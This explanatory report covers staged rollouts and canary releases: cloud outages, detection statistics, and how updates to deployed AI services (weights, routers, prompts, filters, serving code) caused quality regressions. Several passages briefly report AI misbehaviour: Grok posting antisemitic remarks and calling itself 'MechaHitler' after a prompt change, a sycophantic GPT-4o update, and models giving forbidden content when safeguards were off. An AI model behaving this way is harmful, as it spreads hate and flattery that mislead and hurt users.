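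The task processed its list one item at a time, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes (roughly 25%). At that pace, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. The slow pace limited the damage much as a staged rollout would have, but only by luck. Nothing in the process paused to check whether the last few deletions had hurt anyone. The hosting company Laravel (2026) was among the customers affected. Its systems kept working normally, but nobody could reach them for about 3 hours and 15 minutes.

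Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) first notes that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure. Cloudflare was still building the tools that would have released such a change in stages. It plans to add a circuit breaker, an automatic stop that triggers when too many prefixes disappear or when they disappear too fast, whatever the reason.

### AWS: was it a push at all?

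Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that is a less clear example of this pattern. It began in the Northern Virginia region, in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS updates the DNS entry automatically because the machines behind the name change constantly.

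AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that do this work. The Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. The Enactor puts the latest plan into DNS, and for safety three copies of it run independently in three zones. The failure came from an accident of timing between two of those copies:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
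2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and the DNS entry was left with no addresses.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. They restored the DNS entry after a little over two and a half hours, but knock-on failures in other services continued until the following afternoon.

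In one sense this was a push, since every program that looked up the name got the empty entry, but nobody at AWS had released anything. The plans were sound, and trying one on a small group first would not have revealed the fault, which lay in the order in which two programs acted. A rule barring programs from emptying the entry or deleting the plan in use would have prevented the outage. It seems best to count the incident as a push that staging could not have made safe.

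AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the defect, presumably because other regions ran the same software. But the empty entry stayed in one region, so customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged.

### A test for which changes need staging

In all five incidents, the label on the change was a poor guide to its danger. A more useful test asks about its effects:

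- Could a faulty version reach a large share of users before anyone could notice and stop it?
- Could a faulty version make the service stop, refuse legitimate users or give wrong results?

If the answer to both is yes, the provider should stage the change, whether it is a program, a setting, a permission or a file that another program wrote. The staging should happen as the change is sent out to the machines that serve users. Cloudflare staged its permission change too early, among the database machines, and this didn't help.

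Staging also has to give the fault a chance to appear, and here the incidents differ.

| What spread | Where the stages belonged | What a first group would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Google's policy record | Between one region's database and the next | Crashes at once |
| Cloudflare's feature file | Between building the file and sending it to all proxies | Crashes on new proxies, false bot scores on old ones |
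| Azure customers' settings | Where Microsoft had them | Nothing until the clean-up ran |
| Cloudflare's prefix deletions | Between small batches of deletions | Unreachable customers within minutes |
| AWS's DNS entry | Nowhere useful | Nothing, since each plan was sound |

For the Azure settings, the provider needs either longer waits or software that does its risky work before reporting success, which is the option Microsoft chose. For the DNS entry, the provider needs fixed limits on what automation is allowed to delete.

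The test exempts many changes. Cloudflare's *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (2026) describes a faulty automated routing policy that sent wrong announcements to neighbouring networks in Miami. A policy like this, confined to one site, needs less elaborate staging than one that every site loads. The Azure outage began with customers' changes, so a customer's change to its own website is exempt only if the provider has really separated one customer's settings from another's.

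Engineers will not always recognize which changes are risky. Few people asked to list risky changes at Cloudflare in November 2025 would have named a database permission. It is therefore safer if the distribution system stages every change by default and a team has to explain why its change should go everywhere at once.

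## What a canary can detect

A staged rollout is a kind of experiment, with the canary as the test group. Google's definition of canarying includes evaluating the results. Without that evaluation, a slow release only delays the damage a fast one would do.

Before the release starts, the provider has to decide:

- which machines or users form the canary, and how many
- which ones on the old version serve as the control
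- which signals to compare, such as crashes, failed requests or slow responses
- how long the bake time lasts
- what result stops the release, and what result promotes it to the next ring

According to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015), the company's engineers write these decisions down in a "canary spec" for each configuration. In one example, a change goes to 20 servers and then to a cluster of thousands. It fails if people using the changed servers click on links noticeably less often than everyone else.

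### One release, step by step

Suppose a company runs a web service on 100,000 servers and wants to replace version 7 with version 8. It plans to update 1% of the servers, then 10%, then all of them. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this pattern is common at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

1. The release system picks 1,000 servers at random as the canary and another 1,000 as the control.
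2. It installs version 8 on the canary in small batches, so that too many servers never restart at once.
3. It waits for an hour while both groups handle ordinary traffic.
4. It compares the two groups. Suppose the company accepts an error rate on the canary up to a tenth higher than on the control.
5. If the canary exceeds that limit, the system stops the release, puts version 7 back and alerts an engineer.
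6. Otherwise it extends version 8 to 10,000 servers and repeats the wait and the comparison.
7. If that ring passes too, it updates the rest.

The control has to run at the same time as the canary. A company that updates every server on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's will mostly measure the difference between a working day and a weekend. The system also needs to count errors separately for each version, or the canary's errors may be too few to notice in the total for the whole service.

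Google advises ranking signals by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using a dozen at most. For a web service, failed requests and slow responses are good signals. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting users. In a small first ring, Google prefers plain signs such as crashes, and it leaves subtler measurements to the larger rings.

The promotion rule may combine several signals. Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, gives each canary a score out of 100. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a lower "marginal" threshold of 75, then adjusting both by experiment. The right numbers depend on how much an application's measurements normally vary.

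### How large the canary has to be

Suppose a fault strikes each machine independently with probability p. One machine escapes with probability 1 − p, and n machines all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a canary of n machines shows the fault at least once is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of machines the fault strikes | 20 canaries | 300 canaries | 1,000 canaries | 3,000 canaries |
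|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A canary of 1,000 machines has only a 63% chance of detecting a fault that strikes one machine in 1,000. On average, the fault will strike one machine in the canary, but sometimes it will strike two or three and sometimes none. Increasing the canary to 3,000 machines raises the chance of detection to 95%.

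Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to find how common a fault could still be when none of the n canary machines fails. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on p, because if the fault were more common, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures. After a clean test on 3,000 machines, the fault could still affect up to one machine in 1,000, or 10,000 machines in a fleet of ten million.

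When the canary is a fixed share of the fleet, the bound on the expected number of failures is the same for a fleet of any size. If 1% of the machines pass without a failure, the fault would be expected to strike at most about 300 machines (3 ÷ 0.01) in the whole fleet.

Later, larger rings make up for a small first one. If a fault strikes one in 1,000 of the 100,000 servers, a first ring of 1,000 will show no failures more than a third of the time. Once 10,000 servers have version 8, the chance that none has failed is about one in 20,000. About ten servers will have failed by then, a modest saving compared with the 100 that would have failed if the release had gone everywhere. A fault too rare to show up in a small canary is usually too rare to bring down a fleet, unless the conditions that trigger it become more common later.

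The formula treats any failure as proof of a fault, which works only if healthy machines never fail. Suppose one machine in 500 crashes on an ordinary day, and a new version makes an additional one in 1,000 crash each day. A canary of 3,000 machines would average nine crashes a day instead of six. But a healthy canary of that size has nine or more crashes on about one day in seven, so the engineers could not be sure anything was wrong. With 30,000 machines, the averages would be 90 and 60, and chance almost never produces a gap that wide. AI models present the same difficulty because they give some bad answers even when nobody has changed anything.

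The value of n also depends on what the fault affects. If it affects individual requests, n is the number of requests, and Facebook's 20 servers may handle many thousands of those in a few minutes. If the fault depends on the hardware, n is at most 20.

### The July 2024 update as an example

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's July 2024 update crashed 8.5 million machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. With a first group of 0.01%, the number would have been about 850.

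A ring of 850 machines would easily have revealed the fault. Nearly every machine that received the file soon crashed, so p was close to 1. Even if only half of the machines had crashed during the bake time, the probability of at least one crash among ten canaries would have been 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. CrowdStrike has other reasons to want bigger rings, because its new process also checks for computers slowing down and for a sudden rise in false detections, which may take many more machines to detect.

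This arithmetic rests on four assumptions, which apply to canaries in general:

- The canary resembles the fleet. A first ring of Macs would have shown nothing.
- The fault appears within the bake time, as this one would have within minutes.
- Somebody, or some program, watches a signal that the fault changes. A computer stuck in a crash loop sends no report, so the release system has to notice that it has gone quiet.
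- The release can stop in time. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw the file. If the second ring had started automatically after half an hour, staging would have saved far fewer machines.

### How well staged releases work in practice

Microsoft built Gandalf to monitor releases on Azure, its cloud. In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe how an update moves through staging, canary and pilot environments, then lightly used regions and finally busier ones. Azure has more than 300 releases a day, so when machines begin to fail, any of several recent updates may be the cause.

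To find which update is causing faults, Gandalf counts each fault as a vote against the updates that reached the same machine before the fault occurred, giving more weight to recent updates. Faults of the same kind that began before an update arrived count in that update's favour. Gandalf also checks whether the faults are concentrated on the updated machines. If the damage looks wide enough, Gandalf stops the release.

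Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. About 8% of its alarms were false. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious releases before they reached production, and no bad release of this kind caused a high-impact outage. Li and colleagues report 100% recall because there were no such outages, but that figure leaves out any smaller faults that got through.

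The paper's other recall figure, 99.8%, is more doubtful. Gandalf also checked more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage Azure. It caught 37 real faults, missed two, and raised two false alarms. Recall normally means the share of real faults that a system catches, which here is 37 out of 39, or 95%. The higher figure seems to include all the harmless releases as successes.

A 95% catch rate is still very good. But Microsoft did not run part of Azure without Gandalf for comparison, so the study cannot show how many outages Gandalf prevented. The results also don't apply to every Microsoft service. Azure Front Door, which failed in October 2025, put its customers' changes through every rollout stage within minutes.

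Meta's evidence covers more kinds of software. Grubic and colleagues studied three weeks of releases in spring 2023 from more than 30,000 automated release procedures. About 44% of these procedures were for machine-learning models, and Meta normally releases new versions of those models in stages of increasing size too.

| What Meta released | Failed during deployment | Checks raised an alarm, but a person let the release continue | Finished, but engineers later reversed or patched it |
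|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary services | 5.4% | 11.5% | 0.92% |
| The largest services | 6.2% | 41.3% | 3.14% |
| Machine-learning models | 14.3% | 0.0025% | 0.012% |

Grubic and colleagues use the last column as an upper limit on missed faults, because engineers sometimes reverse a release for other reasons. But the column omits faults that nobody noticed, such as a model becoming slightly worse without anyone complaining. This may partly explain why the figure for models is so low.

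Failed deployments at Meta mostly stopped either very early or very late. Many faults show up on a handful of machines, but others, such as a slight loss of speed, become visible only when most of the fleet has the new version. The researchers call these late-appearing faults the hardest problem in releasing software. They recommend updating one whole region partway through a release, so that such faults can appear before the last ring.

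Outage counts give a rougher idea of what changes do. At Facebook, 16% of high-impact incidents over three months involved configuration management, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the company's 2015 paper. Google reports a majority for its own incidents, but its figure also includes new code, so the two are compatible. Both companies canaried many of their changes, so the figures mostly reflect faults that canaries missed or could not have caught.

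### Why canaries miss faults

A canary can miss a fault if its machines lack the feature that triggers it. Suppose an update crashes every machine with an old network card, and 1% of the fleet has one. A canary of 300 machines chosen at random will find the fault 95% of the time. If the vendor starts with its own staff, who all have new laptops, it will miss the fault at that stage. Incompatibility was one of the two most common kinds of fault that Gandalf caught, often because the test environment had newer hardware or software than the machines in use.

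A canary's timing also affects what it can detect. Google warns that one run at a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal problems that appear only in heavy traffic.

Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic problems on Azure appeared within an hour of an update. Gandalf's fast analysis therefore covers the hour before and the hour after an update, and a slower analysis covers 30 days. The slower analysis caught a fault in an update to Azure's networking software, which began crashing machines between 24 and 72 hours after it arrived. The update had installed new drivers everywhere but had skipped the matching firmware on one type of hardware. It was still in the canary stage, so the fault did not reach production.

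Testing an update on more machines can replace testing it for longer, but only for some faults. If a fault occurs at random and at a steady rate, 3,000 machines reveal as much in one hour as 1,000 machines do in three. But a memory leak that takes 30 hours to fill a machine's memory will not crash anything in a one-hour test, however many machines take part.

Facebook's canary process took about ten minutes in 2015. A change that passed then reached hundreds of thousands of servers around the world in about 15 seconds, leaving almost no time to catch anything the canary had missed. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a review of the Facebook paper of the same title, raises slow faults such as memory leaks as an open question.

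The bake time also depends on how often a company releases. A canary can run for days if there is one release a week, but it has to be short if there are 20 a day, or the canaries will overlap. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping tests make each other's results harder to interpret. Microsoft has too many releases for that, and Gandalf sometimes attributes a failure to the wrong one. In one case an update deleted an important folder without causing immediate problems. Machines failed later, when a different update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified the second update as the cause.

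Poor signals caused both misses among Azure's management services. In one, the logs were incomplete, and in the other, the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. A comparison can also fail when the canary and the control share equipment. If the new version overloads a database that both use, both slow down and the difference disappears. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

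### False alarms

A release system that stops too easily will block harmless changes. Meta's configuration changes often affect several services, and a tool called AutoCanary runs a separate test for each service. If any test fails, AutoCanary blocks the change. Each added test therefore lowers the chance that a harmless change gets through. If twenty tests each fail by mistake 2% of the time, independently of one another, together they block about a third of harmless changes.

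@Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer, gives a hypothetical example in which a harmless change passes a set of three tests 86% of the time. Adding three more tests lowers this to 23%, mainly because one of them wrongly fails harmless changes about 70% of the time. Without that test, the figure rises to 76%.

Meta identifies tests prone to false alarms by regularly running each test on a configuration file that no program uses. The file can't break anything, so every failure is a false alarm. AutoCanary then skips the tests that fail too often. On average, this removed over 60% of the false-alarm problem in the AutoCanary runs where it applied. When the account was written, Meta had seen one large incident that a skipped test might have caught, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

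False alarms also make engineers more willing to override real ones. Continuous Delivery 2.0 describes a Facebook engineer who ignored a canary's rejection and released a change that made servers crash. On Azure, Gandalf blocked an update to a service that manages computing resources. The team that ran the service insisted from experience that the failures were unrelated to the update, and the release manager let it continue. The team investigated only after Gandalf blocked the update again in the pilot regions, and found that it had caused the failures.

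The right sensitivity depends on who has to deal with the alarms. A small team may prefer a system that raises an alarm only when a fault is almost certain, while the team behind a critical service may want to see every possible fault. When Microsoft rushed out fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, it set Gandalf to miss as few faults as possible and had enough engineers available to investigate the extra false alarms.

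### What the machinery costs

Meta has rewritten its release tool, Conveyor, from scratch twice in nine years. The current version has 360,000 lines of code and runs on several hundred machines. Gandalf analyses more than 20 terabytes of data a day. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* warns that building a system in-house takes a lot of work and leaves many chances for error, though the post promotes the free tool that Google developed with Netflix.

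Some methods also need spare hardware. A company can keep the old version running on one set of servers while it installs the new one on a second set, which makes it easy to switch back. But this doubles the number of servers. Meta updates its largest service in place because it runs on more than half a million machines.

Releases also take longer. At Meta, half of the deployments of ordinary services finish within about 40 minutes, but the slowest 1% of deployments of the largest services take more than two days. Automation can recover some of this time. Before Gandalf, Microsoft's release managers exchanged emails with several teams to decide whether an alarm was real. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf cut the time for a full deployment by more than half.

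Companies outside the very largest also use canaries. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which rents kitchens to restaurants that deliver, puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary. They see this as protection against faults in the growing amount of code that AI writes.

A vendor whose software runs on only 500 machines can't have a large canary group, whatever its budget. Even if it uses half of the machines as canaries and sees no failures, a fault could still affect more than one machine in 100. It has to rely more on testing before release, although a fault could also harm far fewer machines.

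## What gets updated in a deployed AI system

A canary release compares a new version with an old one, so the provider has to know when the version has changed. This is harder with an AI service than with an ordinary program, because a model can keep the same name while its instructions, its filters or the chips it runs on change. A company has to decide what counts as an update before it can release AI updates the way careful software vendors release theirs.

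### Six layers

The core of an AI service is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to text. The provider can also change five other layers without training anything:

- The system prompt is the provider's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message.
- The router decides which of several models will answer.
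- The serving software runs the model on the provider's chips and turns its output into text.
- Safety filters, often smaller models, check requests and answers and block some of them.
- The product is everything else the user deals with, such as menus, default settings and the record of the conversation.

Customers' control over these layers depends largely on how they access the model. Most people use a finished product such as ChatGPT. Businesses that build their own products send requests through an API (an interface for other programs) and usually write their own system prompts.

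| Layer | Who sees a change | How fast it can spread | Can a customer refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everyone, if the provider announces it | Hours to days | API customers often can, for a time; chatbot users usually can't |
| System prompt | Usually only the provider | Minutes | API customers mostly write their own; chatbot users can't |
| Router | Usually only the provider | Minutes | Sometimes, by choosing a model by hand |
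| Serving software and chips | Only the provider | Minutes to days | No, except by buying the same model through another company |
| Safety filters | Only the provider, until a filter blocks something | Minutes | Rarely |
| Product | Users, if they notice | At once on the web, or with the next update of an installed program | Sometimes, by changing a setting |

These speeds are approximate, and a provider can slow any change by releasing it in stages. Providers also change several layers at the same time. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes cost savings at every major layer of the company's system, including the models and the software that runs them.

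### Model names and pinned versions

New weights are the most visible kind of update. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for ChatGPT's free users and gave paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, as it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The two models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, whether or not its users wanted a change.

A model's name does not reliably identify its version. After that day, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the August version in ordinary chats and the July version in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The name GPT-5.5 Instant had already covered three versions, because OpenAI updated it in May and again in June. On prompts chosen to be difficult, the original version avoided forbidden gore in 60% of its answers, the May version in 80% and the June version in 83%. Ordinary users would have noticed much smaller differences,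 since few write such prompts.

Businesses that use an API can often protect themselves by pinning a version, which means keeping the same model version until they choose to change it. Providers typically offer a model under a dated name, which always refers to the same weights, and under an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

Suppose a bank's program calls a model by the alias "model-5". When the provider points that alias to a new version, the program starts running on different weights, although nobody at the bank has changed the code. If the program had used the name of a fixed version, such as "model-5-2026-03-01", the bank could have tested the new version on its own documents before switching one department at a time. Pinning a version in this way lets a customer run its own staged rollout until the provider withdraws the old version.

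But pinning keeps only the weights the same. The provider can still change the software and chips that run them, and a fault in either affects customers whether or not they have pinned a version. Only customers who download a model and run it on their own machines control the weights, software and chips.

### Serving: three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that served Anthropic's Claude models caused some users to get worse answers (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*).

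The longest-lasting bug was an error in routing requests to servers. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way requests are spread across servers, and the share began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

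The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. This concentrated the harm on certain people. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while other users had no trouble.

A different bug began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code.

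The remaining bug affected how the servers chose words. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the serving software picks at random among the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those candidates. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, but under certain conditions it dropped the most likely one. If the model gives "Paris" a 97% chance of completing a sentence about the capital of France and the software drops it, the software has to choose from the other 3%, and the user gets a wrong answer even though the weights made the right one most likely.

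This was a latent fault, like the mismatch in CrowdStrike's template. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the fault. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Customers could largely have avoided these faults by using Sonnet 4 through Amazon or Google, but pinning the model would not have helped. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs did not affect either service. The services ran the same weights, but for these faults each was largely a separate failure domain.

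### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished releasing the fix on 18 September. On 9 September, it gave users the dates of two of the bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page.

The delay happened even though Anthropic already tried changes on small canary groups, because the bugs barely affected the signals it was watching. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations unless users had reported them, so examples were hard to find. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing.

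Faults that stop a service are much easier to find. On 14 December 2025, a network misconfiguration cut off requests to several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), the company posted a public notice after six minutes and restored service after 78. In September 2026, another failure caused errors on at least five Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records a notice after seven minutes and recovery after 80.

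These were crash faults, which make a system stop or return errors. The bugs of August 2025 were behavioural faults, in which an AI system keeps running but answers or acts worse. A monitor can count failed requests, but a misrouted request still gets an answer, so someone has to judge whether that answer is worse than it should be.

Some engineers thought Anthropic could have caught more with ordinary software testing. Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check single functions. Hearn also criticised the company's remedies for relying on more evaluations of the model's answers.

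The criticism is partly fair. Correctness is easier to define for serving software than for a chatbot's prose, because the same weights and input should produce nearly the same probabilities on any chip. A test could check that the most likely token is still among the candidates. But a simple test might well have missed the token bug, which came and went depending on how many requests were processed together and even on whether debugging tools were on. To fix the problems, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and began running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one.

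Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of fault they are seeing. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI reported an incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), that affected three parts of its API. The first notice did not give a cause, and "degraded performance" on a status page can mean either slow answers or poor ones.

### Routing: the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with an automatic router. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the router assigned each prompt to one of four variants, so users no longer had to choose a model, and there was an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions. Such a router saves money by reserving slow, expensive reasoning for difficult questions.

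The autoswitcher, part of the router, failed for much of a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Presumably many hard questions went to variants that did little reasoning. ChatGPT kept responding, so to users the failure looked like a weak model rather than a broken service.

Because OpenAI had introduced new weights and a new router together, disappointed users could not tell which had caused the problem. The failure also did not explain every complaint. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggests that years of high promises had also made disappointment likely.

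Altman promised to adjust how the router made its decisions, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking manually. Plus subscribers would also be able to keep using GPT-4o, an older model. Customers could refuse part of the update only because OpenAI gave them the option after they complained.

Some users have remained suspicious of routers. In a September 2026 forum post, *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a ChatGPT user reported that answers had suddenly become faster and much worse. The user suspected that OpenAI was silently sending requests to a weaker model, but admitted having no way to check. Though a single post is poor evidence of a fault, it illustrates why routing faults are hard to report, because the user can describe the symptom but usually can't see which model produced it.

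### Prompts: Grok in July 2025

A system prompt is text, so editing it takes no training and little computing power, but an edit can still completely change a model's behaviour.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated some code that feeds into Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to the company, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. During that time Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

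Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply as a human would. Grok was therefore instructed to match the tone of extremist posts too.

xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This is plausible as an account of what changed that night, though only xAI could check it. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because a prompt works only through the weights. The same few sentences might have made another model merely rude. Musk's own first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes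 the model at least as much as its instructions.

Releasing the update to 1% of Grok's conversations would have meant far fewer offensive posts. But Grok answers in public, where a single post can reach millions of people, so even a release that small could have done a lot of damage. A check before release looks more valuable here. xAI could have tested the complete prompt, exactly as the model would receive it, on a few hundred provocative posts. Reviewing the prompt file alone might have missed the fault, because another piece of code added the old instructions. Cloudflare had a similar problem with its feature file, which a program wrote and nobody checked.

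xAI removed the code and published Grok's new system prompt. Publishing prompts lets outsiders notice many changes, as long as the published text matches what the model actually receives. An earlier incident exposed a different weakness. Grok had made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans after an employee got around the company's code review, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* recounts. A staged rollout offers no protection against people who can bypass it.

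### Filters that cover for the model

OpenAI tests its models for forbidden content with the surrounding safeguards turned off, so the results reflect the model alone. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, compared with 97% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the new version anyway and relies on a separate safeguard to keep graphic material from reaching users.

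Using one layer to make up for another is reasonable, and probably cheaper than retraining. But engineers then can't judge whether a change to one layer is safe without knowing the state of the others. If somebody loosened that filter a year later, users would see a weakness the model had always had. A canary release of the filter change could reveal the weakness, but comparing old and new weights wouldn't, because the weights would be the same.

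Filters also vary between users. OpenAI applies stricter limits to people it believes may be under 18, so two people can ask the same model the same question and get different results. Customers can rarely refuse a filter, and a filter meant to prevent misuse would be pointless if they could opt out of it.

### Product: three changes to Claude Code

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users complained about the quality of Claude Code for six weeks in spring 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had made three separate changes to the product, each affecting different users at different times. The model's weights and the API had not changed.

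| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | Cheaper resumption of old sessions | A bug deleted reasoning again at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of messages | Less wordy answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April |

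The change to the default was a judgement that many users disliked, not a malfunction. Anthropic's tests had shown that the new default slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and the company told users about the change on screen. Anyone could switch back with a command, but most users kept the new default. This weakens the protection a setting offers, because customers who are free to refuse a change may still end up with it.

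The deletion bug was more like an ordinary software fault. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning, which it can use later in a task to check why it made an earlier edit. In affected sessions the bug repeatedly deleted that record, so Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The bug got past human and automatic code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

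The bug was hard to catch partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a short test never creates. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Companies often release software to their own staff first, but here the staff's experience was not representative of other users'. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

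The prompt change added an instruction for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. The change passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had released the new prompt on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing the tool before and after that day would have mixed the effects of both.

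A drop of this size is hard for any one person to notice. Suppose Claude succeeds at 70 in 100 coding tasks before the change and 67 after it. A programmer who gives it ten tasks a day was already seeing about three failures a day, and the change would add roughly one more every three days.

Anthropic's remedies are much like those of the software companies. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the exact public version. It also promised a gradual rollout and a "soak period", another name for bake time, for any change that might reduce intelligence. OpenAI had similar trouble that spring and said less about it. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026), the head of Codex acknowledged in May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for 48 hours.

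### How far the likeness to software goes

AI updates reach people much as software pushes do. One company controls every layer of a hosted chatbot and can change most of them within minutes. Many users share the same components, so a fault in a router or a prompt reaches all of them unless the provider releases the change in stages. Most of these incidents came from server settings, serving code, instructions and defaults rather than the weights, and the cloud outages had similar causes.

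Configuration can also affect an AI system as strongly as new code. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol played puzzle games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so that it could continue. With both on, the model scored three times as high and solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup. Claude Code's deletion bug was the same kind of change in the opposite direction. A company that stages new weights but sends out such settings all at once would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

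Faults are harder to recognise in an AI model than in ordinary software. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 has a bug, but one bad answer from a model may be due to chance, because the serving software picks tokens at random and the output varies from run to run. Even repeating the request may not show whether there is a bug. Under Anthropic's token bug, the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

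AI services also lack a specification of correct output for most of what they do. Google's engineers can write down which requests its quota check should allow or refuse, but no one can write such a rule for how long an explanation should be or how long users should wait for a better answer. A more agreeable model may please users but serve them worse, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

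Different measures of the same behaviour can also give different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were acceptable, down from 97% for its predecessor. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, which may explain the difference, but OpenAI said it would keep investigating. A release rule based on the simulations would have stopped this update, even though the update would have passed a rule based on live results.

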